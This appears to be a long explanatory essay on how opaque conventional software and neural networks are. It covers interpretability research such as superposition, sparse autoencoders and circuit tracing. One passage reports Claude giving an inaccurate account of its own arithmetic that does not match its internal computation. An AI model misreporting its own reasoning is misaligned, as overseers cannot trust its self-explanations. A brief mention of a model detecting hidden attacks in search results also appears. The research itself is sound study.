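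An engineer can test where bad answers come from by keeping the weights the same and changing something else, such as the chip, compiler or batch size. Anthropic had evidence of this kind, since the code that reproduced the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, and the two faults on TPU servers did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. If a bad answer appears just as often on every platform, the weights are the most likely cause, although the platforms might still share a mistake, for example in the model's source code.

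Rare faults make such comparisons difficult. If a model usually answers 80% of a 500-question test correctly and its answers vary at random, its score will typically differ from the expected 400 by about nine. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about four questions, so the score would probably not reveal it even if all four answers were wrong. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations and that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

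The comparison would be much easier if the model gave identical answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Once an operator has removed the variation due to batch size, a single changed token on the same hardware is evidence that something in the stack has changed. At present, operators can easily mistake a fault in the stack for ordinary variation.

### Are AI models black boxes?

In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) warn humanities scholars against folk theories about AI models, which seem to work but have no connection with how the system operates. Someone who saw Thai characters in an English answer, for example, might well have come up with such a theory about the model's training data. Offert and Dhaliwal think the statement "AI models are black boxes" sounds obvious but is badly misleading. People can study a black box only by trying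 inputs and looking at outputs, and they end up with folk theories.

Offert and Dhaliwal accept that nobody can easily infer from a network's weights what it does or which data it learned from. But they object that a model rarely consists of a single network, and that developers build on earlier architectures, reuse components and often include whole older models in new ones. People can study the history of these parts even if they cannot read the weights.

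They also suspect that describing AI as a black box benefits some of the people who do so. Companies can use alarming descriptions to make their products seem more powerful, and researchers who develop tools for explaining AI need something to explain. This may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the description is true.

Knowing the history of a model's parts can help with technical opacity. In Anthropic's case, engineers had to know about a workaround from the previous December to understand the failure. Outsiders did not know about the workaround until the company published its report, so the people affected by a failure may not know the history behind it even when others do. This history also helps little with representational opacity. Someone may know who invented attention heads and which earlier models used them without knowing what a particular head in a new model represents.

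Offert and Dhaliwal also warn about the idea of the computing stack. They argue that critics of algorithms often imagine a system as a pile of units, so that exposing a fault in one discredits the whole, as pulling out a block can topple a Jenga tower. This method assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which isn't true of language models or of the many websites whose owners constantly test different versions on different visitors. A single bad answer is therefore only one sample. Offert and Dhaliwal prefer to speak of "pipelines", in which data, weights, databases and several models feed into one another in arrangements that can change with each use.

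A pipeline describes the routing error better than a stack does, because the requests went to the wrong place and nothing underneath the model had broken. The compiler bug also crossed layers, since it became apparent only when programmers changed code above the compiler. Layers are still useful for asking what a programmer cannot see, provided nobody assumes that a fault will appear in the layer that caused it. The problem also affects software that involves no chance, such as the chemistry scripts that gave three answers to one question.

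### Specifications as a standard of error

Conventional software and trained models both rest on layers that hide things, but these cases don't establish that they are equally opaque, because two systems can be opaque in different ways and to different extents.

The layers below the source code usually have specifications. The C standard determines the result of comparing 1 with 255, so one test can show that a compiler got it wrong, even if the tester doesn't know how the compiler works. A processor's manual likewise describes what each instruction should do. By contrast, no document specifies what value a given activation in a trained network should have. People can sometimes judge the network's output, for example by checking whether a chess move is legal, but that standard applies only to the system as a whole.

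Specifications for a system's individual parts let developers locate a fault. Csmith's developers did not know in advance what their random programs should print, so they compared the outputs from several compilers and trusted the majority. They could do this because all the compilers were supposed to implement the same standard, and they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Voting is less informative with neural networks. Two networks trained on the same data can have completely different activations without either being faulty, and if they give different answers, the disagreement does not show which part of which network is responsible.

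If a processor makes mistakes extremely rarely, most users lose little by not knowing how it works, but a company with thousands of machines has more reason to care.

Specifications are not always as helpful as this argument suggests. Some deliberately leave things open. Besides its 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, the 1999 C standard has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options and need not choose consistently. Nothing guaranteed the file order that the chemistry scripts relied on, so the operating systems that produced wrong shifts had not violated any specification. Anthropic's engineers had treated the conversion to 32 bits as a bug, but found that it was the expected effect of a compiler setting that was on by default. In both cases the mistake, according to the specification, was in the program above, but the people who wrote that program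 got no warning from the specification.

A specification can also be incomplete by accident. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof of correctness, and Yang and colleagues found no errors in its optimiser of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested. But its description of one type of processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert generated instructions that the processor could not represent. The assembler, a separate program, caught the error. Yang and colleagues add that automated verification cannot catch many compiler bugs because nobody has written down precisely what the compiler should do in those cases.

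Even with a perfect specification, people find a fault only when they compare the specification with what the machine did. Meta's files were missing for some time before anyone noticed, although the rule that a non-empty file has a size above zero is clear. The advantage also becomes smaller further up the stack because, as Hinsen found, most scientific programs have no detailed specification. A chemist who gets a shift of 172.4 from such a program can check the C standard and the processor's manual, but neither contains the right value for the molecule.

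## Does conventional software show what its states mean, or do the labels?

An expert who searches 50,000 lines of Fortran for the word "temperature" relies on a name that another programmer chose. If that programmer had called the variable `q7`, the program would give the same results, but the expert would find nothing. Perhaps people learn what a program's states stand for only from its names and comments, and the instructions alone are no more informative than a file of weights.

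John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, made a similar argument in his 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He was discussing models that use logic, probability or causal diagrams, which many people consider easy to interpret.

### The sprinkler model

His example is a diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how often it rains and how often people turn on their sprinklers. Either can make a sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Wentworth observes that the same mathematics could describe how well he sleeps and works:

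| Node | Sidewalk model | Sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Season | Season |
| **B** (depends on A) | Sprinkler | Room temperature |
| **C** (depends on A) | Rain | Exercise |
| **D** (depends on B and C) | Wet sidewalk | Sleep quality |
| **E** (depends on D) | Slippery sidewalk | Productivity the next day |

Suppose that in one season B holds on half of all days and C on a fifth, independently of each other. D holds on 90% of the days with B or C and on no other days. Then B or C holds on 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of days, and D on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The arithmetic is the same whether D is a wet sidewalk or a good night's sleep. With random strings for all its names, the model would be as hard to interpret as the unlabelled score program.

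Wentworth says that interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal parts to real objects, though he agrees that a causal model is not supposed to do this for its nodes. Someone who finds a neuron that responds reliably to trees has learned what the neuron corresponds to in the world. The equivalent task for a causal model would be to delete the labels and work out the meanings again, because a node labelled "tree" might not track trees at all. He thinks nobody is better at this than at reading neurons. He suggests we are lucky that deep learning is ahead, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled neuron for one they understand.

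A model can also be linked to the world through its inputs, not just its names. If node B takes its value from a sensor on the sprinkler's valve, it tracks the sprinkler whatever its name is. If an electrician moves the wire to the garage door, the node tracks the door, even though it is still called "sprinkler". Anyone who can follow the wire can discover this without relying on the label. But people also know what a neural network's inputs are, for example the pixels of an image. In both kinds of model, it is harder to tell what the intermediate quantities track, because they have no sensor attached.

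### Replies to Wentworth

One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning", because a person could instead decide in advance what each neuron should mean, set the weights accordingly, and get an interpretable network. Lindner and colleagues later did this with their compiled transformers. On this view, the sprinkler model is easy to interpret because somebody built it by hand. If a computer inferred a causal network with a billion nodes from data, nobody would have chosen what the nodes meant, and another commenter noted that nobody would come up with a billion labels for them.

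According to this reply, the mathematics does not depend on the names, but the names have more value than Wentworth gives them. A label in a hand-built model is a statement by someone who decided what the node was for, so it is good evidence even though that person may have made a mistake. A label that someone attaches to a learned node afterwards is a hypothesis.

Another commenter thought the post's title was too strong because it didn't account for size. Suppose a probabilistic model needs M unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a deep network needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic model is easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, it may still be easier in some sense, but nobody can interpret either. The commenter expected any system with general intelligence to be too large to interpret, whichever method its developers used.

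A researcher in probabilistic programming was more optimistic, citing large models that people have written by hand, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image. These are too complex for any one person to understand fully, but the researcher considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. The other side replied that a program that learned about everything from tires to etiquette might be a billion times more complicated than the small models researchers can now learn in readable form.

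One participant cited decision trees that approximate neural networks, and said that being able to trace a decision back through the tree was already a victory. Another replied that tracing a decision shows how the components produce an output, whereas Wentworth was asking who makes sure that the label in each box corresponds to a feature of the world.

Tracing a decision removes technical opacity, but Wentworth asks about representational opacity. His argument therefore does not show that causal models and neural networks are equally opaque in every respect. A reader who can multiply can follow every calculation in the sprinkler model with random strings, so its only opacity is representational.

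Wentworth also qualified his conclusion in the discussion. He extended the argument to large programs that people write, because variables often come to differ from what they supposedly represent, and he thought many common bugs were of this kind. For example, a lender's variable `income` might hold one person's salary until a programmer adds a partner's salary for joint applications. Any rule that still treats the number as one person's earnings is then wrong, although the variable's name has not changed. But Wentworth added that the problem is much more severe in a computer-generated system than in a human-written one of the same size, which is a more defensible claim than his title.

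### Deep Blue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI. They claim that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, including the numbers it produced while running, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing one would affect its play. They argue that the engineers would not have included a part without knowing what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares think research on neural networks has not reached a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit that they did not calculate this figure.

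Much of this depends on Deep Blue's evaluation function, which Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe as complex and list among the reasons for its victory. A chess program looks several moves ahead and then has to judge the positions it reaches, usually without being able to play on to the end of the game. An evaluation function gives each position a score. A very simple one might be

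score = 1 × extra pawns + 5 × extra rooks + 0.4 × rooks on open files

where an open file is a column of the board without pawns. A side with one extra pawn and one rook on an open file would score 1.4.

The 0.4 in such a formula could come from an expert's judgment or from data. Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, got some of its numbers from data. According to *DT eval tune*, a note by one of its programmers, the team used a tuning program to adjust the evaluation parameters to some 868 grandmaster games, most recently in the summer of 1988. Campbell and Hsu belonged to that team too. (The note concerns only the earlier machine, and the Deep Blue team may have set its parameters differently.)

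An engineer can know what a fitted number is for without having a reason for its exact value. Whoever wrote the formula above would know that 0.4 is the bonus for a rook on an open file, even if a tuning program had chosen the value. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the engineer knows the number's entire meaning is harder to defend. If the formula has no term for king safety, the fitted value of a pawn may include some of its value, much as the vaccination coefficient depended on whether the model included age.

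People also add code to programs without knowing what it does. The climate modeller who multiplied the heat by 0.8 knew only that the temperatures then looked right. Deep Blue is a favourable example of conventional software because a small team built it for a single, well-defined task.

Even so, the comparison identifies a real difference. People decided which features of a chess position Deep Thought's formula should count before the tuning program adjusted any parameters, whereas developers who train a deep network usually don't decide what its internal units should count. The claim about Deep Blue is also about what its builders could have told us. Someone with the machine but without the builders or their notes would have to work out the meanings from its operations. Experiments with programmers give some idea of how hard that is.

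### Experiments with names

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find errors in six 15-line functions. Each function came in three versions, with names that were whole words (`request`), abbreviations (`rqs`) or single letters. Every developer worked with all three styles.

One function was supposed to join two lists of equal length, but it contained the line `result[index + 1] = second` instead of `result[index + length] = second`. Given [1, 2] and [3, 4], it returned [1, 2, 4, 0] rather than [1, 2, 3, 4]. In the version that used single letters as names, the faulty line was `e[f + 1] = h`.

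Developers found an average of 0.78 such errors per minute when the names were words, about 19% more than with abbreviations (0.65) or letters (0.66). Three of the six functions contained syntax errors instead, such as a missing bracket, and the names made no significant difference for these. This makes sense, because a reader can notice a missing bracket without knowing what the function does.

The experiment probably underestimates the effect of removing labels, because even in the versions with letters, comments at the top of each function explained what it did and what every variable meant. Developers could still look up the meanings, though less conveniently. Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded people who could not find an error in three attempts, so the result covers only the speed of those who succeeded. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*,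 a related study of Java developers by Schankin, Berger and colleagues, found a 14% advantage for more descriptive names. The advantage was clear among experienced developers but not among less experienced ones.

Avidan and Feitelson (2017) removed more information in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*. They took six functions from widely used Java libraries, replaced each function's name with `xxx` and left out the comments. Nine professional developers had to explain what the functions did. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names and others started with single-letter names. After at most ten minutes, the second group received some of the original names, and later the rest. The times below show how many minutes the developers took to answer.

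| What the function does | Original names | Letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| **Reverses part of a list** | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| **Finds the first of several substrings** | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
| **Extracts text between two tags** | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| **Repeats a string** | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| **Replaces several characters** | 4.5–10, but half of the answers were wrong | 8–12, all correct |
| **Shortens a string in the middle** | One wrong answer; one person gave up after 21 minutes | About the same time, all correct |

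The difference in time was statistically significant for the first three functions. For two of them, nobody in the group that started with letters answered correctly until they had seen the names of the function's inputs. Everyone in that group also missed that the function for reversing part of a list leaves out the element at the end position. The code showed this with a "− 1", which one participant noticed but understood only when they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`.

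In the last two functions, the original names seem to have hindered understanding. One variable was called `targetString` (with a typing error) but held a whole number, used to calculate how much of the text to keep. The other function replaces each character in one list with the corresponding character in a second list, but its input names, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, led people to think that it replaced one piece of text with another. Two of the four people who saw these names from the start kept that first impression and got the function wrong.

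The times are very rough estimates because there were only nine participants, all men at the same company. However, Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen the functions for their bad names, and were surprised to find naming problems in half of them. Names may also matter less for some tasks. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) reports controlled experiments in which changing the variable names had no significant effect on people's ability to modify code. It adds that some single letters have familiar meanings, such as `i` for a loop counter.

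These results support only part of Wentworth's argument. Without good names, programmers are often slower and miss things that are visible in the code, but they can still work out a lot from the operations. They could do this partly because the experiments left many other labels in place. For example, a reader of `Math.min(a.length, c)` does not know what `a` and `c` are for, but can tell from `Math.min` and `length` that the program takes the smaller of a length and another number.

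Language models also rely on names when they read code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions without changing what the programs did, using similar names, placeholders such as `var0`, or names from an unrelated program. They then tested models on tasks such as summarising the code or matching it with a description. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative, and when the names came from another program, the answers often moved towards what that program did. Special instructions and further training did not remove the effect. It was smaller when a model had to infer a variable's type and could do so from nearby code.

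The large models in this study, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are several generations old. Some evidence from a later model supports the same conclusion. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed code deliberately made hard to read. But accuracy does not always fall as names become more misleading. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that models were about as accurate on the programs whose names had moved furthest from their original meaning as on a comparison group with smaller changes.

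### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

All these readers still had source code. Below that level, a processor is made of transistors, tiny switches that have no names. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined what someone could learn about a processor by studying it the way neuroscientists study a brain.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, which was in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had removed the casing from a chip, photographed its surface through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. That team's simulation reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

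Engineers know how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on and off. Small stores called registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of simple logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods of analysis would produce a description like this.

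Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might think they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

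Damage to a transistor can stop one game from starting but not another, even though the transistor has nothing to do with the content of either. For example, to add 1 and 1 in binary, an adder writes 0 and carries 1 to the next column. If a damaged transistor stops the carry from the rightmost column, 1 + 1 gives 0, but 2 + 1 still gives 3 because nothing needs to be carried. A game that adds two odd numbers while starting up might then fail, while one that never does would run normally.

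Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found a few whose activity was strongly related to it. However, they could tell from the processor's known design that the five transistors they showed as examples were not directly involved in setting the brightness. The relationship probably arose because both the picture and the processor's activity changed as the game went through different stages.

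Other methods gave a mix of true and false results. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in different areas of the chip and found rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. They also tested whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another. This test correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps its results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

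Finally, Jonas and Kording used a method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few patterns. One pattern closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals were real parts of the design, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without that list, they would have seen a pattern that rose and fell regularly, but could not have told whether it controlled the processor or merely accompanied something that did.

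### Why complete data were not enough

The researchers had full information about what the transistors did, so technical opacity can't explain the failure. Part of the problem was the choice of tasks, because starting three games uses only some of the processor's functions, and each game uses many of them at once. Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation.

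The methods also did not suit a system with parts inside parts. One summarised the activity as weighted sums of a few patterns, but the output of a logic gate is not a weighted sum of its inputs. That method also could not represent how gates make up adders and adders make up the arithmetic unit. An engineer would ask what a group of transistors computes, but most of the methods showed which activity occurred together or what stopped working after damage. Many different designs could produce the same results.

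The study therefore shows that a system can be representationally opaque even when people designed every part of it and can inspect every operation. It does not rule out understanding the processor without its documentation. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who understands binary numbers well might be able to search for an adder, and that a hypothesis about the right structure would be reasonably easy to test. A chip designer who has seen many adders would have a large advantage over a method that uses no knowledge of them.

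Someone who has lost the documentation for the 6502 processor can make sensible guesses about it from the documentation of other processors, because chip designers share conventions such as binary numbers, logic gates and registers. Gradient descent does not follow a designer's conventions. A researcher may find something like an adder in a trained network, but has no plan of the network to compare it with and cannot assume that each part has only one job.

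## How far can the representations in neural networks be read?

A simple way to try to read a neural network is to note which inputs activate each unit, or neuron. This sometimes works: certain neurons in networks that classify images respond to curves, for example. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Brain cells may also be polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which became famous for responding to pictures of the actress, also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

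Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify what the parts of a trained network represent and compute. They have a theory of why a single neuron rarely has a single meaning, and they have built tools to try to recover the meanings despite this.

### Three colours in two neurons

The score program stored income and debt as two mixed numbers, and simple algebra recovered both. A network may have to store more quantities than it has neurons. Interpretability researchers call the things a network represents, such as a colour or a topic, its features. A layer's features are in superposition if they outnumber the layer's dimensions, which here are its neurons.

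Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons that has to represent amounts of red, green and blue. Each colour gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−0.5, 0.87)

blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a mixture of red, green and blue by adding their directions in the right amounts. Red raises the first neuron's activation, while green and blue lower it, so the neuron has no single meaning.

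Two different colours can now produce the same activations. A dark red with a third of the full red and no green or blue gives (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, since 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The ambiguity disappears if no colour ever contains more than two of the three, because only the dark red is then possible, but the layer can no longer represent salmon or white.

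To read a colour back, the network can multiply the stored pair by each of the three directions and replace any negative result with zero:

| Colour (red, green, blue) | Stored as | Read back as |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| **Yellow** (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| **White** (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Red is recovered perfectly, yellow is recovered as red and green at half strength, and white disappears. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. This is plausible for text, since any one sentence covers very few of the possible topics.

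Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn in training to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

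Larger layers can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of features that can be active together grows more slowly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, a layer with d neurons can correctly identify any set of up to √d active features, up to a constant factor. For 10,000 neurons, this is on the order of 100 features. Most sets can be considerably larger before errors appear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar limit for decoders that only multiply and add, which need a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of active features.

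Neurons can also lack clear meanings without superposition. In some parts of a transformer, there is no reason to expect single neurons to be more meaningful than any other way of dividing up the activations. As with u and v in the score program, someone could mix the activations and adjust the next weights to match, which would change what each neuron represents but leave the outputs the same.

In both cases, a reader of the network has to look for directions. Anyone who knew that red was (1, 0) and green was (−0.5, 0.87) could read the colour layer easily, but nobody has a list of what each direction represents in a trained model.

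### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the original model and record the activations h of one layer.
2. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers f, none of them negative, and then turns f back into an approximation ĥ of the original activations.
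3. A training program adjusts the autoencoder's weights to lower L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).
4. Researchers look at the texts on which each number in f is highest, and give it a label.

The first part of L penalises inaccurate copies. The second part penalises activity in f, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each h with as few features as possible. λ sets the balance between the two. If the method worked perfectly on the colour layer, h would have two numbers and f would have three, one for each colour.

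L does not measure whether a feature makes sense to people. Researchers hope that the most concise description of the activations is also the most meaningful one, and they often find that it is. But they choose λ and the length of f, and different choices can produce different features. Some features may also not be single directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent work that found features with a more complicated geometry.

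Sparse autoencoders are also poorly suited to working out how features affect one another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature's influence on another through all these neurons produces either an unmanageably large diagram or one that mixes up what happens on a single input with what happens in general.

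Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders, which learn to compute a layer's output from its input, unlike autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's activations. A transcoder has more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers can then study the transcoder in place of the neurons.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this idea to whole language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders to replace all the layers of neurons and called the result a replacement model. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

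To find out how a model answers a particular prompt, researchers record which features are active. They copy the original model's attention patterns into a replacement model, and wherever the replacement's numbers are off, they add the difference as an "error" that nobody can interpret. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

Next they calculate how strongly each feature influences each later one by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight that connects the two. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the later feature's input. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these contributions, together with those of the tokens and the errors, add up to the later feature's whole input. The result is a graph with features as points and influences as lines.

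The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of lines. A program removes the least important points, which typically cuts their number to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines often remain, so researchers sort features with similar roles into groups and label the groups by hand. Finally, they test the graph by changing features in the original model.

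### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once, whereas schoolchildren learn to write down a 5, carry a 1 and then add the tens. One path finds only the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for "the sum ends in 5". Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one of them gives a value near 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

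The feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" resembles an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs such entries because it cannot get from the two numbers to their sum in one step. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose that a feature for "the sum is 5" were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same numbers on the left and the same numbers on the right, so they would give the feature the same total input. The feature would therefore have to be active for at least one of them, although neither makes 5.

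To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of chosen features in the original model. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, which kept the original tens digit but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. They advise readers to be skeptical of this sort of numerology. The broader prediction held up better, since interfering with the last-digit features left the estimate of size mostly intact, and interfering with the estimate did not change the last digit.

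Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same addition feature active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a list of citations that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude correctly predicted that the volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as they expected.

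They also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation doesn't match the graph. Claude had presumably learned it from texts in which people describe their own arithmetic.

### How much have researchers explained?

In a 2023 briefing, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that "recent advancements" had resolved the black-box problem, and it later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* collects the reactions. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, later conceded it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement,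 called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it.

Results from two years later also contradict the claim. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Without error corrections, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence, so the replacement would probably do better on ordinary text. These figures measure different things, and none measures how much of a whole model people understand.

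The graphs also omit an important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the graphs can show which information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

Other groups have since taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

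*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of interpreting a network into taking it apart, describing what the parts do and checking the descriptions, and identifies unsolved problems at every stage. Networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, and the methods that divide them differently, including sparse autoencoders, lack solid theoretical foundations. A bad division undermines the later stages because the researcher will be describing parts that the network doesn't really have.

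Some researchers start from a human concept and search the network for it. They may train a probe, a simple model, to predict from the network's activations whether, say, a sentence is about France. Sharkey and colleagues note that a successful probe shows only a correlation, so the network might never use the information the probe found.

Developers can also try to train networks that are easier to interpret. For example, they could force most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a person can follow them. This might make a network less capable for its size, because superposition lets a network store more features in the same number of neurons. A network with a separate neuron for each feature would need many more neurons.

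### Words a model is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of labelling features by using the model's own vocabulary as labels. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts because the model might use a concept in an unusual way in any single prompt.

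The averages for each layer form a matrix J. To read the activations h at that layer, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses at the end to turn activations into a score for each token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations would, on average, dispose the model to say.

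Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its answer only counted to five, but in the middle layers the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or a possible hidden attack in its search results.

When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss how this finding relates to a theory of conscious thought in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

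The lens reads only part of the network. In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Even in the layers where it works well, it can't read most of the model's features. More importantly for representational opacity, the lens looks for things the model could put into words. Humphreys worried about representations that people have no words for, and a method that produces lists of words is unlikely to find those.

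### Robin Hill's white box

Many of the remaining features may have no meaning that people could recognise. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, argues in a post for Communications of the ACM that deep learning is a white box. She says we know exactly how it works but "can't force the results into our familiar concepts". She was replying to the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who had written that nobody understands how large AI models work.

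Hill argues that the search for meaningful nodes in neural networks is misguided. She imagines a network that recognises dogs. People are puzzled because no node seems to stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, but she sees no reason why one should. People may not know which features they use themselves. They might believe they recognise a dog by its fur when they actually go by its gait or the tilt of its head. Western societies also once explained personality in terms of bodily fluids such as phlegm, and nobody today would expect to find a node for phlegm.

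Her claim that we know how deep learning works concerns technical opacity, and it is true for anyone who has the weights and can record every operation. Some evidence supports her argument about dogs, which concerns representational opacity. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

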